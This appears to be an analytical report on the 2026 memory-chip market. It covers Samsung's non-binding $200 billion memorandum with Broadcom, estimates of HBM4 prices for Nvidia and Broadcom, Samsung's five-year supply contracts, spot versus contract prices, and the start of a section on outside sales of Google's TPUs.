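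Some press accounts made the memorandum sound much firmer than it was. *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, and *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips* (Leong, 2026) both reported that Samsung had won a contract to make chips for Broadcom. There was no contract or order, and the $200 billion included memory as well as 2-nanometer manufacturing. Reuters was more accurate in The Express Tribune's *Samsung, Broadcom sign $200b AI chip deal* (2026), which called the agreement a pact and a memorandum of understanding. 조 was more accurate still, writing in the opening sentence that Samsung had begun talks toward memory and manufacturing contracts worth $200 billion.

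### How much memory $200 billion implies

JPMorgan estimated that 90 to 95 percent of Broadcom's purchases would be memory, which is $180 billion to $190 billion of the $200 billion, or $36 billion to $38 billion a year. The bank also expected Samsung to remain a main supplier of HBM to Broadcom, as 박 reported in August. The headlines about 2-nanometer chips were about the remaining $10 billion to $20 billion, which is for manufacturing. That is roughly the size of the $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla that Samsung won in 2025.

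The yearly figure is an average that combines a bank's estimate with a rough total from the companies. The length of the period is also uncertain. Dividing by five is right if the period includes all of 2026. If it starts at the signing, it runs for about four and a half years, to the end of 2030, and the average rises to between $40 billion and $42 billion.

Broadcom's purchases are more likely to rise each year than to stay level. A five-year total of $185 billion averages $37 billion a year. Spending that much on Samsung memory would take nearly a third of the AI revenue Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027 but only a sixth of what it expects in 2028, and Broadcom also has to pay SK hynix. If purchases grew by a hypothetical 30 percent a year, they would start at about $20 billion and end at about $58 billion. Any steady growth would put the early years below the average.

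How much memory Broadcom would get for a given sum also depends on the price. At the average HBM price TrendForce gives for 2026, $1.74 per gigabit, $36 billion would buy about 72 million stacks of 36 gigabytes. At the $3.84 it forecasts for 2027, the same sum would buy about 33 million. These averages cover different mixes of HBM generations, and some of the $36 billion could go to other kinds of memory, so neither figure is an estimate of Broadcom's order. But they show that higher prices could bring the memorandum to its $200 billion even if Samsung shipped far fewer stacks than the companies had in mind in July.

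### Why Samsung agreed to a longer period

In December 2025 Samsung reportedly would not commit beyond the next year. Seven months later it signed a memorandum that runs to 2030, even though its position had become much stronger. It did so partly because the memorandum required it to give up less. A one-year supply commitment means setting aside memory for a customer. The memorandum sets out a longer relationship with no disclosed price or volume, so Samsung could sign it and still benefit from later price increases.

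Samsung had also come to favor long-term agreements in general. *Samsung Sharpens HBM Strategy, Seeks Long-Term AI Customer Deals* (ANI, 2026) reports that at a strategy meeting in June 2026, Samsung executives discussed supply plans for HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E and separate approaches to Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google. Samsung said that customers had asked for long-term contracts and that it had already signed some. It expected these contracts to make demand easier to predict and production easier to plan. Google, listed alongside Broadcom, buys the HBM for the MediaTek version of its TPU itself.

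Samsung hardly needed Broadcom's money by then. The whole $200 billion, about 290 trillion won, is less than the operating profit of roughly 370 trillion won that 박 and 박 expected Samsung to make in 2026 alone. But Samsung did need more manufacturing work for its foundry business, which was still losing money. Son In-jun of Eugene Investment & Securities did not expect the business to turn a profit until the fourth quarter of 2027, as 권 reported. Broadcom's 2-nanometer orders would help fill the factories, and a well-known customer might attract others. Broadcom probably had more leverage over Samsung in foundry work than in memory, but that leverage was shrinking too. By August Samsung had raised prices by as much as 15 percent for new orders on some of its 4- and 5-nanometer processes, because customers who could not get capacity at TSMC were coming to it, according to a Reuters report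 that 박 cites.

Broadcom needed memory more than before. On the day of the signing, Nvidia and the SK Group announced a partnership that included long-term memory supply from SK hynix, Broadcom's other main source. In September, Tan told investors in remarks quoted by Constellation Research that Broadcom had secured enough supply to meet its AI revenue forecast for fiscal 2027, but that demand was even higher. Broadcom would therefore lose sales if it turned down memory over price.

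### Has a binding contract followed?

Neither company appears to have announced a binding contract under the memorandum. A month after the signing, 박 still described it as an MoU under which the companies would pursue cooperation. The reported October agreement on prices may be the first firm step.

Samsung and Broadcom may also have a contract that neither has made public. On October 20, Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* that Samsung had five-year supply contracts covering 100 percent of its HBM. If that is true and Samsung is still selling HBM to Broadcom, Broadcom must have signed one of them. But this inference holds only if the 100 percent figure is exact and counts only actual contracts. Bloomberg had already counted the July memorandum as a contract.

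## What Nvidia pays for memory and what it gets

Neither Nvidia nor its suppliers publish what Nvidia pays for HBM. Press reports and analysts' notes put the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack at roughly $550 to $700 in 2026 and $900 to $1,400 in 2027. The price Broadcom reportedly matched is probably in the upper half of the 2027 range, because Samsung was asking for more than SK hynix.

### From $500 to $1,300 a stack

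In late 2025, the Korea Economic Daily forecast that twelve-chip HBM4 would sell for about $500 a stack in 2026, according to TrendForce. Twelve-chip HBM3E cost roughly $300 at the time.

SK hynix and Nvidia reportedly settled on a slightly higher price, which TrendForce put in the mid-$500s and the investor site iTiger put at about $560. According to iTiger, Nvidia resisted at first because it expected Samsung and Micron to offer HBM4 in large volumes too, but after a standoff it paid what SK hynix wanted. Higher costs explain some of the increase over HBM3E. TrendForce reported that SK hynix's production costs rose by roughly 30 percent, mostly because TSMC now makes its base die. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia may raise prices as it pays Samsung double*, from November 2025, puts the rise at 50 percent. It also reported that Samsung would get a price in the mid-$500s, more than double the roughly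 $250 Samsung had charged for HBM3E.

By February 2026 Samsung was seeking a higher price, reportedly around $700 for HBM4. GMT8 Press' *Samsung is reportedly negotiating the price of HBM4 at around $700* (2026) describes this as 20 to 30 percent above HBM3E, but that doesn't match any of the HBM3E prices above. The summary probably confused HBM3E with SK hynix's HBM4, since $700 is 20 to 30 percent above the roughly $550 SK hynix was getting. It is unclear whether Nvidia agreed to $700. Parameter's *samsung stock hits record high as hbm4 chips priced 30 higher* still described it as an asking price and cited a Chosun Ilbo report that SK hynix might try to match it.

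*HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026), citing an October 2026 Korea Economic Daily report, says that a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack that cost about $600 in 2026 could cost roughly $1,300 in 2027. The $600 figure is plausible as an average across suppliers. The Asia Business Daily reported that SK hynix had about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4 orders for 2026. If Nvidia paid $560 for each of those stacks and $700 for each of the rest, its average was about $607.

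The $1,300 figure is less independent than it looks, because it works out at about $4.50 per gigabit, the price Samsung was already asking of its major customers at the start of October. Hart also describes the increase as 121 percent, but a rise from $600 to $1,300 is 117 percent, and the 121 percent figure matches TrendForce's forecast for the average price of all HBM. Samsung later said it had sold out at its target prices, which makes it more credible that some customer paid $1,300 but doesn't show that Nvidia did.

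### Nvidia's discount at SK hynix

Cantor, an American investment bank, has given the most direct evidence that Nvidia pays less than other customers. Its analysts attended FMS, a memory conference in California, in early August 2026, talked to people in the industry, and obtained SK hynix's HBM4 prices for three customers. *"HBM4 헐값이라더니"…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reported these as $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. At those prices, a 36-gigabyte stack costs Nvidia $1,152, Broadcom $1,296 and AMD $1,440. Broadcom would be paying SK hynix 12.5 percent more than Nvidia does.

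There are reasons to doubt the dollar amounts. Cantor's sources presumably included employees of memory companies, which benefit when investors and customers believe that prices are high. Cantor also heard that HBM4 prices were already fixed, but TrendForce found talks over 2027 stalled that same month, and SK hynix announced only in late October that it had finished them. Other reports put SK hynix's prices much lower than Cantor's $4 per gigabit. Before the conference, its rumored price for Nvidia was in the mid-to-high $2 range. In October, 권 reported that some SK hynix HBM4 had only just reached the low $3s. At $3.20 per gigabit, a stack would cost about $920.

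The order of the three customers is easier to believe, since in the rumors of a lower price, SK hynix also gave Nvidia a large discount. If Samsung ranked its customers in the same way, matching Nvidia's terms would have cut Broadcom's price by about 11 percent. But Samsung had a different history with the two companies, and was discounting HBM3E for Broadcom in 2025, when Nvidia had yet to approve it. In October, Samsung was also asking its major customers for about $4.50 per gigabit, which is Broadcom's supposed price at SK hynix. Broadcom could therefore have matched Nvidia's terms by accepting Samsung's standard offer, paying no more than it was paying SK hynix and getting no concession from Samsung.

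### Why forecasts for 2027 range from 44 to 121 percent

Analysts' price forecasts in August were lower than the forecasts reported in June and July. In June, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecast that contract prices would reach several times their existing level. In July, Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, reported that industry sources thought prices could more than double. In August, Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* (2026) gave an average increase of 44 percent. On the same day, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) relayed two higher estimates from the Korean outlet Bloter, more than 50 percent from unnamed analysts and about 79 percent from the bank UBS.

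TrendForce's own forecast, a 121 percent rise in the average HBM price in 2027, followed on September 29. TrendForce had raised its earlier figure because it now expected the shortage to last longer, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). KB Securities, a Korean broker, forecast that Samsung's HBM prices alone would rise more than 100 percent, according to *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (Moon, 2026).

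Some of these forecasts are for contract prices, and others are for the average price of everything sold. The average can rise much faster than the price of any one product if buyers are also moving to a more expensive product. Suppose that in 2026 HBM4 costs $2.08 per gigabit and makes up 40 percent of the gigabits sold, while HBM3E costs $1.50 and makes up the rest. The average price is $1.73. If in 2027 HBM4 rises to $4.20 and HBM3E to $2.40, and HBM4's share doubles to 80 percent, the average rises 122 percent, to $3.84. If the shares had stayed the same, it would have risen only 80 percent, to $3.12.

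The shares and the $4.20 are assumptions chosen to land close to TrendForce's averages, but a shift of that size is realistic. 이데일리's *삼성전자, 내년 HBM 가격 2배 뛴다…D램 공급 부족 장기화* (2026) has HBM4 rising from 40 to 80 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue. In this example, the price of HBM4 rises by 102 percent and that of HBM3E by 60 percent, so no buyer faces a 121 percent increase for the same product. A forecast of "more than 50 percent" for contract prices and one of 121 percent for the average price could therefore both be correct.

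Samsung's percentage increase is also higher because it had been selling HBM3E for about $100 a stack less than SK hynix, so the same HBM4 price is a bigger rise for Samsung.

The remaining differences are mostly due to when the estimates were made. The August forecasts came while buyers and sellers were deadlocked. By October the talks were closing, on better terms for the sellers than brokers had assumed. 권 reported that, according to the analyst Son In-jun, brokers had expected HBM4 to average about $3.50 per gigabit in 2027, while Samsung was getting $4 or more. TrendForce's October range was $3 to $5 for HBM4 and above $5 for HBM4E. The HBM4 range includes nearly every price reported for Nvidia, so it is little help in judging which is right.

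### Where Nvidia's bargaining power comes from

Nvidia orders more HBM than anyone else. Cantor's contacts spoke of shipments of about 15 million GPUs, presumably for 2027. If those GPUs averaged 256 gigabytes of HBM each, they would need about 31 billion gigabits in total, roughly what the whole industry sold in 2026, based on Hart's estimate of a $54.6 billion market and TrendForce's average price of $1.74 per gigabit. The calculation is rough, but orders of that size explain why a memory maker plans its factories around Nvidia.

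Nvidia also commits early. According to GMT8 Press, SK hynix set its 2026 price for Nvidia in August 2025, before most of the surge in ordinary DRAM prices. Nvidia had thought $560 a stack was too high, but a year later SK hynix was reportedly charging it about twice that for the following year's stacks. The early agreement was worth hundreds of dollars a stack, although neither side could have known this at the time.

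Nvidia's power to qualify or reject a supplier has visibly affected prices. In 2025 SK hynix charged about $350 for a twelve-chip HBM3E stack, while Samsung, whose memory Nvidia was slow to approve, charged about $250, or nearly 30 percent less. Notebookcheck attributes the difference to Samsung's certification problems. Once Samsung's HBM4 was good enough for Nvidia, Samsung could ask for more than SK hynix did.

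Nvidia was more flexible in its requirements for HBM4. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *"Samsung Is More Expensive"...Nvidia Activates Two-Track HBM4 Strategy* described it as buying both a high-end grade and a cheaper one. It reportedly still pressed SK hynix for "top performance supply". But a buyer that can use slower memory in some of its products doesn't have to pay whatever the fastest supplier asks, and it keeps more suppliers in contention. Nvidia may therefore have at least two HBM4 prices that Broadcom could have matched.

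### What limits it

Nvidia can credibly threaten to reject a supplier only if another can replace it. Only three companies make HBM4, and Nvidia needs all of them. In February 2026 SK hynix had passed its tests and was about to begin large-scale shipments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Asked for Faster Delivery... Samsung Was Already Ready*. At the time, TrendForce expected Micron to complete verification by the second quarter. By the autumn, none of the three had much left to sell. Hart reports that Micron had sold all its 2026 HBM and had agreements for most of its 2027 output at significantly higher prices. Cantor's contacts said the industry's 2027 supply was already sold out in August.

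The makers could also earn more from ordinary DRAM, because HBM prices, set yearly, had missed the surge in ordinary DRAM prices. In January 2026, analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit to rise 116 percent for ordinary DRAM that year and only about 8 percent for HBM (S&P Global, 2026). TrendForce's June analysis, which accounted for chip size, production losses and price, found that a wafer of DDR5 for 64-gigabyte server modules began to bring in more revenue than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter. By August, HBM was about 40 percentage points less profitable than DDR5, according to Bloter.

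A memory maker could therefore turn Nvidia down and earn more. At the end of June, Chiang (2026), in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*, relayed Korean reports that SK hynix was slowing the conversion of production lines to HBM4 and shifting capacity to ordinary DRAM. SK hynix is Nvidia's largest HBM supplier, so even the rumor would have strengthened the sellers' position in the talks. TrendForce expects HBM to use 22 percent of DRAM wafers and provide 9 percent of DRAM bits at the end of 2026, rising to 30 percent of wafers and 13 percent of bits a year later. By those figures, a gigabit of HBM uses nearly three times as much wafer as a gigabit of other DRAM, in line with Micron's estimate.

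Nvidia has responded by using less memory in each GPU. It originally planned to use twelve-chip stacks of HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, its main new product for 2027. In June, TrendForce put that version at 384 gigabytes per GPU, well below the terabyte SemiAnalysis had expected a year earlier, though the two may count GPUs differently. By August, Nvidia was also considering eight-chip HBM4E and both eight- and twelve-chip HBM4. Eight-chip stacks would cut capacity by a third, but the same supply of DRAM chips would make 50% more stacks. Cantor's contacts described this as a way to keep GPU shipments up when memory is short, and did not take it as a sign of weak demand.

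TrendForce expects eight-chip stacks to cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit than twelve-chip stacks, because each stack needs a base die however many chips sit on it. If a twelve-chip stack costs $4.50 per gigabit, or about $1,300, an eight-chip stack would cost between $950 and $1,040. Nvidia would then pay 20 to 27 percent less per stack for 33 percent less memory.

Nvidia can also pass on some of the cost. It planned to raise server prices by more than 15 percent in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that TrendForce relayed. The Taiwanese broker Fubon estimated that Nvidia could keep a gross margin of 75 to 80 percent this way, even if the HBM4 in a Rubin system cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E. But a supplier that knows Nvidia can raise its own prices has less reason to lower its own demands, and Bloter expected the server increases to reduce resistance to higher HBM prices.

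Memory costs have still put pressure on Nvidia's margins. In November it forecast a fourth-quarter gross margin of 71 to 72 percent, lower than in the third quarter, even though third-quarter revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier, according to 이 (2026), in *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*. The forecast is below Fubon's range, though the planned server increases had not yet taken effect.

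### Who supplies Nvidia

SK hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to the Counterpoint Research figures that Hart cites. Counterpoint forecasts that Samsung will narrowly overtake SK hynix in HBM shipments in 2027, and that Micron's share of shipments will rise from 20 percent to 21 percent.

Micron could do better than that if its expansion succeeds. It was making 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025. It plans to add capacity for up to 60,000 a month by the end of 2026, according to *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026). Samsung's gains depend partly on its yield, the share of stacks that work. Its HBM4 yield had reportedly risen to around 80 percent by August, according to *Samsung, SK hynix's HBM4 Push Puts HBM, General Memory Pricing* (TrendForce, 2026).

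Nvidia relies on SK hynix more than the market as a whole does. Hart cites a UBS projection that SK hynix will supply about 70 percent of the HBM4 for Rubin, close to the two-thirds that The Asia Business Daily reported in February. Samsung and Micron would share the rest, but no reliable figure for the split between them has appeared.

So Samsung's price for Nvidia applies to less than a third of the HBM4 in Rubin. Cantor's prices for SK hynix are $4.00 per gigabit for Nvidia and $4.50 for Broadcom. If Samsung charges both companies $4.50, Nvidia would pay an average of $4.15, with 70 percent of its memory coming from SK hynix and, for simplicity, the rest bought at Samsung's price. Broadcom would pay $4.50 overall, about 8 percent more, despite paying the same price as Nvidia at Samsung. The gap is much wider if SK hynix's price for Nvidia is really in the low $3s.

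### Nvidia's custom HBM4E

NVHBM, Nvidia's custom version of HBM4E, will make Nvidia's price even harder to match. Shaik reported that Samsung agreed to use a TSMC base die for NVHBM, which means giving up an advantage that analysts had seen in Samsung's ability to make the whole stack itself.

Other memory makers are also changing how they obtain base dies. Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, wrote in September that Micron had confirmed TSMC as the maker of its next base die and that SK hynix was reportedly considering Intel alongside TSMC. If all three put their DRAM on base dies that TSMC makes to Nvidia's design, their stacks will be more alike. Nvidia could then switch between suppliers more easily and regain some of the bargaining power it lost in the shortage. However, Hsiao questions whether a second source for the base die would automatically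 be cheaper, and TSMC's advanced processes have many other customers.

The base die is a large enough part of the price for this to matter. TrendForce's premium for eight-chip stacks gives a rough idea of how large. If each DRAM chip costs one unit, and the base die and everything else that doesn't depend on the number of chips cost *f* units, the price per chip is (12 + *f*)/12 in a twelve-chip stack and (8 + *f*)/8 in an eight-chip one. For the eight-chip price to be 10 percent higher, *f* must be 3, which is 20 percent of the twelve-chip stack's price. For it to be 20 percent higher, *f* must be 8, or 40 percent. On a $1,300 stack, that would be $260 to $520. The lower end is more likely, because SK hynix's 30 percent cost increase would make up 23 percent of its new cost if it came entirely from the TSMC base die.

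Broadcom and Nvidia could pay Samsung the same amount for memory and still appear to pay different prices, depending on who makes the base die and who pays for it. As a made-up example, suppose Samsung charges each of them $1,000 for the DRAM chips and stacking. Samsung makes Broadcom's base die for $300, while TSMC makes Nvidia's for $400. Broadcom pays $1,300 in total and Nvidia pays $1,400, so Broadcom appears to have the better price. If Nvidia instead buys the base dies directly from TSMC and sends them to Samsung, Samsung's bill to Nvidia falls to $1,000, and Broadcom appears to pay 30 percent more, even though the only change is who pays TSMC. Development fees could distort the comparison further, since a customer may pay for the design up front and get a lower price per stack.

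Samsung also has reasons to want more custom memory products. It planned to start sending customers samples of custom HBM in 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Plants the HBM4 Flag First... World's First Mass Shipments to Nvidia*. In November 2026 it promoted the logic designer who had led that work to vice president. 이 (2026), in *삼성, HBM값 하락 대비 고심...'커스텀 설계'로 수익성 방어키로*, presented custom design as a way to protect Samsung's profits if HBM prices fall. Once supply recovers, customers can easily use competing suppliers to bargain down the price of a standard stack, but this is much harder when only one supplier makes the stack. Broadcom could also get a custom version, for a later TPU or another customer's chip.

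This will be a minor problem for most of 2027, because most deliveries will be ordinary HBM4 and TrendForce expects HBM4E production to increase only gradually from the second half of the year. But if Broadcom's agreement runs beyond 2027 and ties its price to Nvidia's, Broadcom and Samsung will need a rule for comparing stacks that no longer use the same base die.

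## Samsung's five-year contracts with data center companies

On July 30, 2026, six days after signing the memorandum with Broadcom, Samsung told investors that it had five-year memory supply agreements with its five largest data center customers and was close to signing five more large buyers. By the end of October it had signed ten customers and was negotiating with another ten. The contracts cover DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage, and reduce the output left for buyers without contracts.

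### What Samsung said and which customers it meant

Kim Jaejune, Samsung's head of memory sales, gave the fullest account of the contracts on the company's July earnings call (Samsung Electronics, 2026). Each contract lasts five years. Once a year the two sides can agree to extend it by a year, for example from 2030 to 2031, so the customer keeps about five years of supply ahead of it. Kim said that almost every major customer wanted such a contract, but that Samsung could not accommodate them all and was giving priority to buyers who accepted binding terms and could give assurances about their future demand. Broadcom could probably give such assurances, since it has a long-term agreement to supply Google's TPUs.

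Samsung did not name the customers. Fortune (2026) suggested that the first five might be Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft, while Money Today (2026) stated as fact that they included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google is therefore a likely signatory, but its contract may have little to do with TPUs, because its ordinary servers also use a lot of DRAM. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) reported industry speculation that the second five might include OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom. Broadcom could be one of the customers that signed between July and October, but Samsung has not confirmed this.

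Samsung said in October that some customers with contracts had nearly agreed to extend them, and that the extensions requested went far beyond what it had expected (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*). Some also asked for more memory during the years their contracts already covered, but Samsung had little to spare. Phone and car companies were now asking for contracts too.

### How the contracts work

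A long-term contract has to hold even when prices fall and the buyer could get the same memory for less elsewhere, or when prices rise and the seller could earn more from someone else.

Samsung has confirmed two terms that protect it against a fall. One is a large advance payment, which works like a deposit held for the length of the contract. Samsung had received about a quarter of these payments by the July call and said that confidentiality agreements prevented it from giving the amount. *삼성전자 계약부채 8.5조 급증…글로벌 고객, 메모리 '선점'* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung's contract liabilities, which are payments for goods it has yet to deliver, rose by 8.5 trillion won in the second quarter to 23.6 trillion, presumably because of the new contracts. If that increase was exactly a quarter of the deposits, they would total about 34 trillion won, or $24 billion. That is only about three and a half weeks of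 revenue for Samsung's chip division at its second-quarter rate. The estimate could easily be off by a third or more, since some deposits may have arrived before April or in July, and contract liabilities also include payments for other products.

The other confirmed term is a minimum price for what Kim called mainstream products. Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Finalizes Long-Term Contracts with Five Big Tech Companies* (2026) translates the phrase as "general-purpose products", which would normally mean ordinary DRAM and NAND. Samsung has not said whether HBM also has a minimum price.

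It is less certain whether prices reset periodically. Industry sources told 박 that the big memory makers renegotiate prices every year or half-year, within limits such as a floor or a maximum change. Samsung's HBM business appears to work similarly. In July the company said it had signed HBM supply agreements for 2027, but in October it was still negotiating 2027 prices. A customer can therefore secure volume before it knows the price. Broadcom's reported October agreement may have been a price reset of this kind.

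Analysts disagree about whether Samsung's contracts also have a price ceiling. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* describes long-term memory agreements as having price bands, and predicts that Samsung's price increases will slow as it signs more of them. In May, 김 (2026) of IBK Securities had concluded in *메모리 장기공급계약(LTA)에 해답이 있다* that the contracts would not hold prices down in a rising market, but acknowledged that their terms mostly had to be inferred. Bank of America took a similar view, according to 박. Samsung's average DRAM price rose 20 percent in the third quarter, according to a transcript in 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026). TrendForce had forecast that contract prices for server DRAM would rise 13 to 18 percent. These figures show no sign that ceilings held Samsung's prices below the market, though they cover different products and some of the contracts were very new.

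Samsung has also not disclosed a penalty for customers who refuse delivery. Micron has a take-or-pay penalty, under which a customer owes a set amount even if it does not take the memory. By the end of July, Micron had signed 16 long-term contracts, and 14 of them had a combined minimum value of about $100 billion, according to 박. Prepayments and other financial commitments came to $22 billion, including $18 billion in cash. Samsung calls its contracts binding but has not disclosed what happens to a customer's deposit if the customer stops buying.

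An example with invented numbers shows the effect of these terms. A buyer commits to a million memory modules a year at a price that resets annually to the market price, which is $100 when the contract begins. One version of the contract has a floor of $80 and a ceiling of $130, and the other has only the floor.

| Market price at the reset | Buyer pays with floor and ceiling | Buyer pays with floor only |
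|---|---|---|
| $160 (rising market) | $130 | $160 |
| $100 (no change) | $100 | $100 |
| $60 (falling market) | $80 | $80 |

With both a price floor and a ceiling, the buyer saves $30 million a year in the rising market and overpays by $20 million a year in the falling one. With only the floor, it still overpays in the falling market but saves nothing in the rising one, so it would accept the contract only for the guaranteed supply. If Samsung's contracts have no ceiling, its customers have accepted similar terms.

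In the falling market, a deposit may not be enough to keep the buyer in the contract. If the buyer expects the price to stay at $60 for three more years, it would expect to save $60 million by leaving, which is more than the $40 million deposit it would give up. Under a full take-or-pay clause, it would save nothing by leaving.

Long contracts have failed in other industries. LG Energy Solution's 9.6 trillion won contract to supply Ford with batteries ended early as demand for electric cars weakened, according to *배터리의 LTA와 무엇이 다른가…AI가 바꾼 메모리 공급계약* (박, 2026). Roh Geun-chang, head of research at Hyundai Motor Securities, told 박 that memory is different because demand for it depends on companies' long-term investment plans for data centers, while battery demand depends on consumers. That makes a sudden collapse less likely, but a few companies account for most of the investment, and they can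 change their plans too.

Flat or falling DRAM prices could first test the contracts before they are halfway through. 이 (2026), in *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'*, reported in December that some forecasts have prices leveling off in the second half of 2027 and possibly falling in 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028, partly because a new factory takes more than three years to start producing wafers. Samsung benefits if customers believe this, but the construction time does limit how quickly supply can grow.

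### How much of Samsung's output is under contract

Published figures range from 60 to 100 percent, largely because they measure different things. Samsung's own figure is 60 to 70 percent of planned DRAM and NAND capacity. In July it said it would easily reach that level once it closed the pending deals. In October it said its target of 60 to 70 percent of 2030 capacity was coming within reach. TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026) relayed a claim from the Seoul Economic Daily that Samsung had already allocated about 70 percent of its capacity through 2031, which goes further than anything Samsung had confirmed.

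According to Shaik's October report, five-year contracts cover 70 percent of Samsung's general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM. Three days later, CriticalPixel's *Samsung 2027 Memory 80% Sold* (2026) cited a KB Securities estimate that long-term deals covered about 80 percent of Samsung's 2027 memory output.

These two reports are compatible. If all HBM and 70 percent of other DRAM are under contract, the combined share depends on how much of the DRAM is HBM. TrendForce's forecasts imply that HBM will take up about 26 percent of the industry's DRAM wafers on average in 2027. If the same is true at Samsung, about 78 percent of its DRAM wafers would be under contract, close to KB's 80 percent. Measured in bits, the share would be 73 percent, because HBM makes up only about 11 percent of bits. KB's figure may also include NAND and deals shorter than five years, so the close match could be partly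 coincidence.

The figure of 100 percent for HBM needs the most caution. Samsung has confirmed only that it has sold all its HBM for 2027, which it could have done without five-year contracts for all of it. If Shaik's figure is right, a new customer could not get Samsung HBM before the 2030s unless Samsung expanded its output or an existing customer gave up some of its share.

### Prices inside and outside the contracts

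Contracts protect the customers who sign them partly by shifting the shortage onto other customers. Suppose a maker produces 100 units when customers want 110. If it spreads the shortage evenly, each customer gets about 9 percent less than it wants. But if customers with contracts want 70 units and receive them all, the others want 40 and get 30, which is 25 percent less than they want. Han Dong-hee, an analyst at SK Securities, said in the article comparing memory with batteries that more long-term contracts could push spot prices up.

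TrendForce, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reported on September 1 that a 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack cost $2,100 on the spot market, four to five times the price under long-term contracts. That implies a contract price of $420 to $525, which is consistent with the October price of about $430 a stack.

The $2,100 is harder to accept as a market price. Spot sales of HBM are probably rare, since each stack is qualified for a particular processor. The same report gave a spot price of around $3,500 for sixteen-chip HBM4, which was still being prepared for mass production. That price could have come from samples or brokers' quotes, but neither would show what a large buyer without a contract pays. The gap between the spot and contract prices also depends on when the buyer signed. At TrendForce's forecast for 2027, HBM3E under contract would cost $660 to $720 a stack, so $2,100 would be about three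 times as much.

The Seoul Economic Daily also cited Korea International Trade Association figures on exports of DRAM for AI chips. Between May and July, the number of units fell 13.2 percent, from about 682 million to 592 million, while their value rose 18.5 percent, from $11.43 billion to $13.55 billion. The average price per unit therefore rose 36.6 percent, from $16.76 to $22.90.

These figures support the general picture of South Korea exporting fewer units at higher prices. They do not separate spot sales from contract sales, so they cannot support the claim that spot prices were four to five times contract prices. They also do not give a price for HBM3E, because the category includes low-power DRAM. The average of $22.90 is far below the price of any HBM stack, so cheaper chips must make up most of the units.

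Even the 36.6 percent rise may overstate how much prices went up. If an HBM stack costs $450 and counts as one unit, each percentage point increase in stacks' share of exported units raises the average price by more than $4, and the average rose by only $6.14 in total. A shift toward HBM would also reduce the number of units, because a dozen DRAM chips that might have been exported separately would count as one. Prices certainly rose over these months, but the export data cannot show by how much for any one product.

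### When supply is worth more than a discount

If the spot price is even roughly right, a small delivery shortfall can cost more than a good discount saves. Suppose one supplier offers HBM3E at $430 a stack and delivers every stack. Another charges 10 percent less but fails to deliver one stack in 40, and the buyer replaces the missing stacks at $2,100 each. The average cost per stack is about the same from both suppliers. With any larger shortfall, the discounted supplier costs more, even if the buyer can find qualified replacements.

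Kim Sun-woo, an analyst at Meritz Securities, told 박 that the memory contracts reserve future supply without a price concession. Older long-term contracts often gave buyers a lower price in return for steady orders. The new ones require buyers to pay a deposit and at least a minimum price, and large companies are still competing to sign them.

Broadcom's position therefore depends on how much memory Samsung has to deliver to it as well as the price. Nvidia raised its long-term purchase commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter and said the new ones were mainly for memory, according to a Tom's Hardware report cited by TrendForce. That $160 billion increase, spread over all of Nvidia's suppliers, is not far below the $200 billion in Broadcom's non-binding memorandum with Samsung. If Broadcom has matched Nvidia's price without a similarly firm commitment on volume, it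 could still run short of memory when Nvidia does not.

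## The sale of TPUs to companies other than Google

For years, a company that wanted to use a TPU had to rent it from Google. Broadcom now supplies TPUs directly to Anthropic, and in 2026 Google also began selling them for use in other companies' data centers. Outside sales will probably be large in 2027, but Anthropic accounts for most of the known volume, and much of what Broadcom expects to ship to Anthropic after the first gigawatt has not been announced as a firm order.

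### How an outside company gets TPUs

| How the customer gets TPUs | Who owns the chips | Whom the customer pays | Google's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents them in Google's cloud | Google | Google | Google decides what to offer |
| Buys a system from Google for its own data center | Probably the customer | Google | Google is the seller |
| Rents them from another cloud company | Unclear | The other cloud company | Google agrees to supply the systems |
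| Buys them from Broadcom | The customer or its lenders | Broadcom | Almost certainly necessary, but the terms are not public |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced the direct sales in April 2026 in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that financial trading firms and some AI developers wanted TPUs on their own premises, and that selling to them would give Google economies of scale. Alphabet warned that this revenue would vary with the timing of shipments, which suggests that customers buy the hardware outright, since rental income would be steadier.

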